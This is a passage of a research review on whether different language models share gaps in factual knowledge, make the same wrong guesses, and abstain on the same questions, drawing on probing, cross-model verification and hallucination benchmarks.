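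Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did not use this cut-off in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 questions to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. The questions covered people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

They then tested whether a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, could identify correct answers. For each question, they paired every right answer with every wrong one and scored the probe by the share of pairs in which it ranked the right answer higher. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the B58 name with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses". There were two right answers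 and four wrong ones, so eight pairs. The model's output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

In 9% of questions, about one in six of those the models never got right, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Eight failures, or even 1,000, therefore do not prove that a fact is absent. The probe found no such complete knowledge in the other five-sixths. It could have missed some, since a linear classifier detects only part of the information in the activations, and it could have ranked some answers first by luck when there were few wrong candidates. If the Arabic facts are similar, most of the unknown ones are missing, but a substantial minority may only be hard to recall.

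### How reasoning helps a model recall a fact

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasoning helps models recall facts. It compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning turned on and off, using the same weights, and measured how often at least one of up to 100 sampled answers to a question was right. Reasoning raised this share for every model on both question sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult and mostly niche questions. Questions that required several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so reasoning probably did not help only by breaking questions into parts.

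Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length, gave a single-attempt accuracy of 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Writing the phrase only once helped less.

The content of the reasoning also matters, because recalling related facts can help a model recall the one it needs. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the list as context, with any statement of the answer removed. It answered correctly again, but when given meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

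This is cleaner evidence of failed recall than the encoding test in WikiProfile, because the model produced the helpful context itself, without outside information. It also suggests why recall is harder for a little-documented entity. A model has many facts about Nepal's monarchy to start from, but it may have no other facts about Tierhan. Recalling false related facts can also make the final answer less accurate. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact the model had recalled along the way was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of that difference arises because harder questions produce more errors of both kinds, but a smaller gap remained between attempts at the same question.

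With 100 samples, a model can get one answer right just by guessing more widely, especially when the answer is a year, so Calderon and colleagues checked how consistently models were right. In models trained to think, thinking increased the number of facts that they got right almost every time, which wider guessing would not do. Three Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, got more facts right at least once but fewer right consistently, so much of their apparent gain may be guessing.

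### What each explanation implies for shared gaps

None of these experiments set out to test whether different models fail to recall the same facts, so the implications for shared gaps are partly inference. If every model lacks a fact because common web text lacks it, neither more reasoning nor a second model will help. If a model has stored the fact but can't recall it, recall could depend on how its developer trained it, so a second model might answer correctly even if it learned from the same pages.

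Some evidence suggests that recall depends on training. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 encoded almost the same share of WikiProfile facts, 91.1% and 92.1%, but directly recalled 45.0% and 56.6%. In *Inside-Out*, the probe's score was on average 57% higher than the best score from the model's outputs for Gemma 2 9B, but only 14% higher for Llama 3 8B. These models differ in data and architecture as well as training method, so the comparisons can't isolate the cause.

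Changing the training of a single model gives stronger evidence. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-20B for answering trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on separate TriviaQA test questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The training did not supply the answers to those questions, so the model must have become better at using what it had already stored, or at guessing.

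The same training barely helped with obscure facts. On SimpleQA, the original version of the harder benchmark, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) suggests this is likely because reinforcement learning improves recall by rewarding right answers that a model already gives occasionally, so it can't help if the model never gives the right answer. Differences in training may therefore create different gaps among moderately rare facts but leave every model unable to recall the rarest ones.

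Models may also fail to recall the same facts for the same reason. If web pages nearly always mention the band before its bassist, every model learns the fact in that order. Twelve of the 13 models in WikiProfile did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but there was little or no gap when they could choose from four options. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) found a similar pattern for rare words in 14 models from seven families. In both English and Chinese, every model that could not produce a word recognised it among four options more often than not. Recognition is easier than recall, and a model can sometimes eliminate the wrong options, but the pattern shows that many models fail in this way.

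A quality check by Calderon and colleagues gives a more direct indication. They looked for facts with at least one question that Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 all failed, both with and without thinking. They found 237 and removed 43 because the questions were poor. With thinking, each model failed on 12 to 23% of facts, so if their failures were independent, all four would fail on the same fact only once or twice in the benchmark. Some of the remaining 194 facts were included because of a shared failure on a text-completion or multiple-choice task, and two of the models are closely related, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded all but about 40 facts, or 2% of the benchmark. It had therefore apparently stored most of the 194, even though it and the other three models all failed the same question about each one.

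## Comparisons across models: do they give the same wrong answers?

Two models that don't know where Nuala Tierhan was born may both answer Dublin, or one may answer Dublin and the other Cork. To find out which is more common, researchers have to compare the models' wrong answers on questions where neither abstains. They have done this mostly with multiple-choice tests, and much less with open questions about obscure subjects.

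### How often two guesses coincide

Suppose two models know nothing about a fact and guess independently. If they give answer *a* with probabilities *p*₁(*a*) and *p*₂(*a*), the chance that they give the same answer is

Σ *p*₁(*a*) × *p*₂(*a*)

added up over all possible answers. If both models guess with the same probabilities, this is the sum of the squared probabilities, Σ *p*(*a*)².

If two models independently generate a birthday for Tierhan, with all 365 dates equally likely, the probability that they match is 365 × (1/365)², or 1/365, so their answers will almost always differ.

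Nationality is different because a name can strongly suggest it. Suppose both models guess Irish 90% of the time, British 6% and American 4%. They then give the same answer 82% of the time. If Tierhan is Irish, most of these shared answers are correct. But if she is an American with an Irish name, both models are wrong 92% of the time, and in 88% of those cases they give the same wrong answer.

A birthplace falls between these extremes. In the table, both models guess Dublin 40% of the time, Cork 10%, Galway and Limerick 6% each, Sligo 2%, and 36 other places 1% each. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

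| Question and correct answer | Most likely guess | Both give the same answer | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday (any date) | Any date, 0.27% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Birthplace (Sligo) | Dublin, 40% | 18% | 19% |
| Nationality (American) | Irish, 90% | 82% | 88% |

Models probably don't spread their birthday guesses evenly across the year. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. 1 January is a common placeholder in databases. If two models each guessed it 5% of the time and spread their other guesses evenly, the chance that they gave the same date would nearly double, to 0.5%.

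Models also make some kinds of mistake more often than others. In a test of 2,000 facts, *FactNet* (2026) found that 34% of hallucinated answers confused related entities with similar names, and 28% substituted one date for another, such as a date of death for a date of birth. Two models that both made that substitution for the same person would give the same wrong date of birth.

The formula applies when models sample their answers at random, but many tests take each model's most likely answer instead. If that answer is Dublin for two models, with a probability of 40% in each, both will answer Dublin every time. Agreement between models therefore depends on the test's settings as well as on what the models have learned.

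### Agreement on multiple-choice tests

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used published answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

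HELM's questions have three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would agree at a rate of 0.33. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, so the chance rate there is 0.13. The actual rates averaged 0.60 on HELM and 0.42 on Hugging Face. Agreement was above chance for 97.5% of model pairs on HELM and every pair on Hugging Face.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. On HELM, the researchers' regression implies an agreement rate of about 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Some pairs almost always agreed. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 picked the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public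 connection between them.

Even independent guessers would agree more often than random picking predicts, because some wrong options attract more guesses than others. If one wrong option on each HELM question attracted 75% of wrong guesses and the other two split the rest equally, two models that guessed wrong independently would choose the same option about 59% of the time. The average agreement on HELM could therefore arise just from the same options being plausible to different models, though that may itself be due to similar training data.

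Faulty answer keys can make errors look shared, just as they can with gaps. Accurate models make fewer real errors, so faulty questions should make up a larger share of the questions that two such models both get wrong. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend among 130 models. Their measure, CAPA, starts from the sum of *p*₁(*a*) × *p*₂(*a*) over a question's options, averaged over all questions. It then adjusts for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

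CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means that two models agree no more than expected by chance. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA was higher among more accurate models. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend.

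CAPA also counts agreement on correct answers, so shared gaps can raise it even when the models' wrong answers match only by chance. For example, if two models know the answers to the same half of a test with ten options per question and pick wrong options at random on the other half, their CAPA is 0.38. Kim and colleagues' measure is better for comparing wrong answers because it leaves out every question that either model got right.

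In a much smaller test that included newer models, Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 four-option, graduate-level science questions. Ding's chance baseline preserved how often each model wrongly chose each letter, because models can choose some positions in a list more often than others. The GPT-4.1 models, for example, tended to avoid option D regardless of its content.

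| Models compared | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 71 models on HELM (average pair) | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models on Hugging Face (average pair) | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% (10 of 15) | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% (10 of 14) | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% (6 of 12) | 27% |

The result for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Ding describes the whole comparison as exploratory. On six of the questions, all four models were wrong. On one of these, they all chose D although the answer key listed B, so the key may be wrong.

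### Wrong answers in the models' own words

All these tests are multiple choice, and someone else wrote the wrong answers. A model might pick a tempting option that it would never have come up with on its own, and even models guessing independently will often make the same mistake when there are only three or nine wrong options. Most open questions about a rare entity have many more possible wrong answers, so these results don't show how often two models would invent the same birthplace for Tierhan.

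Ding's audit suggests that the number of possible answers affects how often wrong answers match. When GPT-4.1 models got a science question wrong, different runs often gave the same wrong answer. The audit also included AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and there the wrong answers were often scattered across different numbers.

A literature search found no study designed to measure how often unrelated models give the same wrong answers to open questions about rare real entities. Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* comes close, because it used agreement on wrong answers to help identify models that share weights. This implies that independently trained models share fewer wrong answers than closely related ones, but it does not show how many they share.

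*HalluScore* (2026) compared which questions models hallucinate on, but not the answers they gave. The overlap was 69.8% for two Qwen models and 65.8% for two DeepSeek models, while GPT-5's overlap with most other models was often below 35%. Models that hallucinated more also overlapped more, which would happen by chance alone.

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write four-option questions about made-up concepts in 17 college subjects, from physics to religion, and mark one option as correct. Other models, and the same models in new sessions, then tried to answer the questions. Because the concepts did not exist, the models could not have learned the answers from their training text.

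The answering models chose the marked option 54% of the time, against 25% by chance. When the model that wrote the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, the figure rose to 86%, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph. Both figures exclude refusals, which were common for some models on questions written without a paragraph. Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of those questions, compared with 87% of the questions written after a paragraph.

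Simple clues explain part of this result. For most of the models that wrote questions, the marked option was the longest in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. Always picking the longest option would still score well below 86%, as the researchers did when they guessed the answers to 340 questions. Older models such as GPT-NeoX 20B could not reliably pick the marked option, but recent small models could, even without training to follow instructions. The models evidently tend to favor the same invented answers. However, they were choosing from a list and might have invented different answers if asked to write their own. All of them date from 2024 or earlier.

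In Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, the models wrote the false names themselves. Six models wrote code in the programming language Rust for 2,794 tasks, and 22% of the crates (packages of Rust code) they referred to did not exist under that name.

Many of the false names were real modules, or sections, of existing Rust code, such as "thread" in the standard library, which the models had mistaken for separate crates. Of these names, 55% came from more than one model, and the average Jaccard overlap between two models' sets was 0.44. Among the other false names, only 25% came from more than one model, and the average overlap was 0.16. These lower figures are a better guide to how often models invent the same name, because the higher ones reflect a common confusion about real modules.

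Even 25% is far more than random strings of letters would produce, but these names were not random. About 86% of their occurrences were within five single-character changes of a real crate's name, and all the models could draw on the same task descriptions. Five of the ten most frequent false names, including "tu32" and "thashset", also look like real Rust types with a stray "t" in front. If the program that extracted the names from the code added that letter, the error would have created false overlap between the models.

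### Using one model to check another

If models usually make different wrong guesses, disagreement between them can reveal those errors. Checks that use a single model look for disagreement among its own answers to the same question, so they miss a hallucination that the model repeats every time. Another model may give a different answer.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested this on open questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and a third set, SQuAD. For each question, they sampled ten answers from the model under test and ten from another model, the verifier. A language program then scored how far each answer implied the others. They combined two kinds of disagreement:

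score = (1 − λ) × disagreement within the tested model + λ × disagreement with the verifier

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the answer is more likely to be a hallucination.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random correct one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the best gains over checking the tested model alone averaged 0.10 on TriviaQA and SQuAD and 0.07 on Natural Questions. Existing single-model checks already came close to the best result a trained neural network could get from the same answers, so there was little to gain without a verifier.

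Even a verifier weaker than the tested model could help, though it was best to consult it only when the tested model's own answers were neither clearly consistent nor clearly inconsistent. The models were all fairly old, and the question sets mostly cover well-documented subjects.

In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had the verifier read the tested model's answer, without writing its own, and measured how improbable the words were according to the verifier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this gave an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the tested model's own uncertainty. The results were less consistent on TriviaQA without supporting text, which is closer to recalling facts about entities. Of the four pairs of models in the main results, a signal from the verifier worked best in the two with the largest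 accuracy gaps, while the tested model's own uncertainty worked better in the other two.

Larger groups of models can vote on an answer. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) formed teams from 15 models and divided about 40 sampled answers per question equally among the members. They chose the most common answer and treated a wide spread of answers as a sign of hallucination. In teams of strong, similarly capable models, accuracy was on average 1.3% higher than when the best member supplied all the answers, and 3.7% higher than with the median member. AUROC for detecting hallucinations was 1.8% and 5.6% higher in the same comparisons. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, so these modest gains may understate the benefit of teams on questions with more possible wrong answers.

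The gains can be larger in mathematics. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between different models was better at picking out correct solutions than asking a model to score its own. On the 2024 AIME problems, selecting by agreement did as well as a perfect selector choosing from the same candidate solutions. Errors that the models shared still limited accuracy, but they amounted to only about 1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A wrong calculation can end in many different numbers, so models are less likely to agree on a wrong number than on a predictable guess about a person.

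### When both models make the same guess

These checks fail when the models agree on a wrong answer. Till and colleagues warn that if only one model in a team gets a niche fact right and several others share a hallucination, the others can outvote it. This warning applies directly to rare entities.

Agreement between two models is better evidence when they would be unlikely to guess the answer. Suppose that each model has independently learned 20% of a set of obscure facts and guesses the rest. If they agree on a birthday, it is correct about 96% of the time, because two guesses rarely coincide. For birthplaces, suppose that the models guess with the probabilities given earlier and that people's real birthplaces follow the same pattern. If both answers are Dublin, they are right about 64% of the time. If both are Sligo, the figure rises to about 79%, because neither model would be likely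 to guess Sligo.

The same problem affects models that grade other models' answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key to grade the others. Models less accurate than the grader received inflated scores, because the grader marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that graders also gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

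Choosing a verifier from another developer may help less than one would expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studies false agreement, in which two models both accept a false statement. The formula for the correlation between two models' gaps applies here too, so the rate of false agreement depends on each model's error rate and on how strongly their errors are correlated. If each model wrongly accepts 20% of false statements and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing both error rates to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%, so a more accurate verifier can help more than a more independent one.

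The researchers found a similar pattern in 15 open-weight models, using linear probes to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models in different families, but false agreement was only slightly lower across families (8.9%) than within them (9.8%). With another type, it was slightly higher across families. The statements mostly tested reading comprehension, sentiment and common knowledge, so the results may differ for rare facts.

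Adding more models also provides less independent evidence than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. They calculate that the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

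The way a user asks for a second opinion can also create false agreement. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two models that both get it wrong necessarily agree. Models can also be biased towards saying yes. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, pairs of models both accepted 30.2% of false statements when answering in text, but 13.3% when the researchers made them accept statements only as often as the probes did. A user checking a claim that Tierhan was born in Dublin is therefore probably safer asking the second model where she was born, without mentioning Dublin. A model that would have said yes to Dublin may name Cork instead, which shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong.

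## Tests of what models say when they do not know

A model that doesn't know where Nuala Tierhan was born can name a town anyway or abstain. Some researchers test this by asking about things that do not exist, so any substantive answer is invented. Others ask about real facts and count how often a model abstains when it doesn't give the right answer. The two tests can give very different results for the same model.

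### Questions about things that do not exist

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) used a program to make up 62,411 terms and entities. For terms, it joined parts of real words and put the result into a real phrase. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule", and "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry". For entities, it combined common name patterns with rarer words, producing names such as "Delta Air train crash" and "Octave of Florian". The researchers then searched for every candidate in Dolma v1.7, an open corpus of more than 2.6 trillion tokens, and discarded the 28% that appeared there.

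The study tested 23 models, six of them on the full set. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained. Abstaining included expressing doubt, pointing out a problem with the question, asking for more context and suggesting a similar name the user might have meant. The hallucination rate here is the share of all replies that did not abstain.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? | Average |
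|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% | 16.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% | 33.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% | 73.3% |

The six models invented answers twice as often when asked what something was or meant as when asked whether it existed (33.4% against 16.2%). A question about meaning presupposes that the thing exists, as does asking where Tierhan was born. That can't fully explain the difference, because questions about dates and places presuppose it too, and Llama 3.1 8B invented less often on those than when asked whether the thing existed. Jung and Gonen suggest that models invent answers more easily when a question has many possible ones. In line with this,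 questions about a term's origin, uses or related concepts drew more inventions than questions about its date or place.

Newer and larger models were not reliably better. On a subset of 1,060 invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave a meaning for 42%, compared with 33% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among Qwen 3 models, the rate of invented meanings for entities fell from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 10% at 14 billion, then rose to 24% at 32 billion. Training on a specialist field had mixed effects. Google's medical model MedGemma invented much less about medical terms than the general model of the same size (47% against 90%), but a legal version of Mistral invented more about legal terms than the general version (90% against 64%).

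An abstaining reply can still contain false claims. Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted the "Delta Air train crash", then described a 2017 incident in Atlanta that the researchers marked as invented. They inspected 64 abstaining replies by hand and found false information in 11.

### Models that also doubt real things

A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% on this benchmark. To check for that, Jung and Gonen asked the same types of question about real things that appear at least 500 times in Dolma. Many models abstained much more on invented things than on common ones. But Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which had the lowest hallucination rates, also tended to abstain more on common things. Their low rates may therefore come partly from a general tendency to express doubt.

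Some of those abstentions are reasonable, though. The questions came from fixed templates that don't suit every subject. A model asked where photosynthesis started might reply that photosynthesis has no single place of origin, which would count as abstaining even though the model knows what photosynthesis is. Replies like this made up a much larger share of abstentions on common things than on invented ones, so the comparison probably makes cautious models look worse at telling the two apart than they are.

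### Whether invented entities can stand in for rare ones

Jung and Gonen argue that models treat invented entities like rare real ones. This would be useful for testers, who can invent as many entities as they like and don't need an answer key to mark the replies. The study compared invented things with real ones that have at most 15 exact matches in Dolma, using eight models, four types of question, and separate sets of terms and entities. Across these 64 combinations, abstention rates on invented things had a correlation of 0.78 with those on rare things, but only 0.31 with those on common things. Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare things, for example by saying that they had no information or by suggesting another name.

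A test in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It used 350 short questions, including some about invented artworks and research papers and some about real but little-known ones. Models tended to abstain on the invented items but answer wrongly on the real ones. The researchers suggest that a little-known name has often left some trace in the training data, which makes a model more likely to guess, while an invented name has left no consistent trace.

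| | PhantomBench | HalluHard's short questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented items | 2,260 terms and entities built from parts of real names | 50 artworks and 50 papers |
| Real items | 2,193 terms and entities with at most 15 exact matches in Dolma | 50 artworks by lesser-known artists and 50 papers with fewer than 50 citations |
| Typical questions | Does it exist? What is it? When? Where? | What are the artwork's dimensions? What is the paper's DOI (its permanent identifier)? |
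| Models | Seven small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Larger models, including GPT-5.2 |
| Comparison | Whether abstention rates on invented and rare things rise and fall together | Whether models abstain more on invented items than on real ones |

The two results are compatible, because a high correlation doesn't require the abstention rates to be equal. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 60% and 30% of questions about invented things, and on 45%, 30% and 15% of questions about rare ones. The correlation is 1, even though every model abstains twice as often on the invented things. The 64 combinations also reuse the same eight models, so part of the 0.78 reflects that some models are more cautious than others about anything unfamiliar.

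The kind of question probably matters as well. A model may recognise the title of an obscure paper without having learned its DOI, and the familiar title is then evidence that an answer exists. If filtering removed every page about Tierhan from a model's training data, the model would recognise her name no better than an invented architect's. If one page remained, the model might recognise her name but not recall her birthplace, which is closer to the situation in HalluHard.

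PhantomBench also can't show how often models are wrong about rare things, because a model that answers a question about a real thing may be right. Invented names are useful for comparing how cautious models are and how wording affects their caution. But a model's abstention rate on invented names probably overestimates how often it will admit to a gap about something real.

Answer length also affects abstention. Fan and colleagues found that models abstained substantially more on these short questions than in the main part of their benchmark, which required long answers with citations. Without web search, 84% of the claims in Claude Opus 4.5's long answers to research questions had a faulty citation or were not supported by the cited source.

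### Abstention in Arabic and English

Aijaz and colleagues used their bank of questions from Arabic Wikipedia to measure how often models abstain on real facts. For each model, they took the facts it almost never got right and counted those where it hedged in at least one of its eight replies, for instance by saying "I don't know".

| Model | Unknown facts with a hedge, Arabic | Unknown facts with a hedge, English |
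|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

When Llama-3.1-8B did not know a fact, it hedged ten times as often in Arabic as in English. It lacked most of the facts in both languages, so missing knowledge alone can't explain when it hedges. All five models hedged more in Arabic, although the gap was much smaller for gpt-oss-120B.

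A fact counted as hedged if the model hedged in at least one of eight replies, so a user would see far fewer hedges than these figures suggest. Gemma-4-12B hedged in only about 1% of its individual replies to the Arabic questions. The prompt included an instruction to answer concisely but no invitation to abstain.

The researchers detected hedges by searching for 13 phrases across the two languages, so they could have missed other expressions of doubt, perhaps more often in one language than the other. Qwen3.6-35B's rates may be too high. It ran out of tokens while still reasoning in 19.7% of its replies, and the grading program then treated the reasoning as the answer, so a passing "I don't know" could count as a hedge.

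Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both this study and PhantomBench. In English, it abstained in about 93% of its replies about invented things in PhantomBench, but in this study it hedged at least once on only 5% of the real facts it didn't know. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since PhantomBench's judge accepted many more kinds of reply as abstentions than this study's list of 13 phrases could. The prompts also differed. Still, the gap is large enough to support Fan and colleagues' finding that models abstain more readily on invented things than on real facts they don't know.

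### Current frontier models

The most up-to-date comparison of frontier models comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a set of difficult questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to make it clear if they do not know, because that is better than giving a wrong answer.

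If *c* answers are correct, *p* are partially correct, *i* are incorrect and the model abstains *a* times, then

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

This hallucination rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. For example, a model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 100 wrong and abstains on 300 has a hallucination rate of 25% (100 of the 400 it didn't get right), although only 10% of its replies are wrong. Its net score is 50. A model that abstained on everything would have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the first round of tests.

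Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The table therefore lists its results separately from those of the first version. Figures marked "about" are calculated from published figures.

| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
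|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | v1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 70% | 46 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | First | 36% | about 31% | about 33% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | First | 39% | about 39% | about 22% | 64% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | First | 39% | about 49% | about 12% | 81% | about −10 |

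Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 64% for Grok 4. How much a model knows evidently does not determine how often it abstains.

The two current models differ much more. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than any other model, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score because it gave so few incorrect ones. When they did not answer correctly, Claude Fable 5.1 usually gave a wrong answer and Gemini 4 Carbon rarely did. But their accuracy differs by about nine points, so they failed on different sets of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon may also have abstained on some questions it would have got right by guessing.

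Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its accuracy can't be much above 48%, because it isn't among the top three for net score, where third place is 46. Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) has the second-highest net score, 48.

The results for Claude Fable 5.1 may include some answers from a different model. In an article about the earlier Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that Anthropic's system can send questions flagged for safety to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about 8% of tasks across Artificial Analysis's wider set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The entry for Claude Fable 5.1 is also labelled "fallback".

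According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Mythos 5 may therefore have abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly.

### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning before answering makes some models abstain more and others less. On Fan and colleagues' short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning turned on, especially on little-known real items, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less. Fan and colleagues suggest that more effective reasoning helps a model detect gaps in its knowledge.

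In Aijaz and colleagues' tests, changing the reasoning setting had little effect on how often models abstained. Raising gpt-oss-120B's setting from low to high increased abstentions from 1.3% to 2.6% of its replies in Arabic, while turning reasoning on in Gemma-4-12B reduced them from 1.1% to 0.3%. Even at the high setting, 73.6% of gpt-oss-120B's replies were confident wrong answers, though this figure excludes the questions on which it mostly ran out of tokens.

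Jung and Gonen report that reasoning models invent more than other models, but the models they compared also differ in many other ways. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, has the highest average in their main results. Changing the reasoning setting within one model, gpt-oss-20B, is a better test. When asked where a made-up term came from, it invented an answer 73% of the time at the low setting and 44% at the medium setting. But at the medium setting it finished only a quarter of its replies to these questions, and it is unknown how the rest would have ended.

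### Whether models abstain on the same items

None of these researchers compared two models' abstentions question by question. In their results, models differ widely in how often they abstain, which limits how far they can agree on particular questions. But the results do not show whether two models that both abstain fairly often abstain on the same questions.

If Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both lacked the same 1,000 Arabic facts and each hedged at its usual rate, Llama would hedge on 515 and Gemma on 55. The Jaccard overlap between the sets of facts they hedge on would be at most 0.11, even if Gemma hedged only where Llama did. Qwen3.6-35B would hedge on 701, so its overlap with Llama could range from 0.22 to 0.73, with 0.42 expected by chance. A measured overlap well above 0.42 would suggest that something about the facts makes both models hedge.

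Two models can also respond alike simply because neither of them abstains. If they abstain on shares *u* and *v* of the facts they both lack, and do so independently, the chance that both abstain or both answer is

*uv* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*)

If two models each abstain on 5% of questions, independently of each other, they will both answer or both abstain on 90.5% of them. The two Gemma-4 models hedged on just 0.1% of their unknown facts in English, so they must both answer without hedging at nearly every gap they share. This agreement reflects how rarely they hedge and does not show that they recognise the same gaps.

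*HalluScore* compared the questions on which different models hallucinate, but the overlaps also don't show how far the models share gaps in knowledge. A model can avoid hallucinating by knowing the answer or by abstaining, so the overlaps reflect both shared gaps and shared ways of responding.

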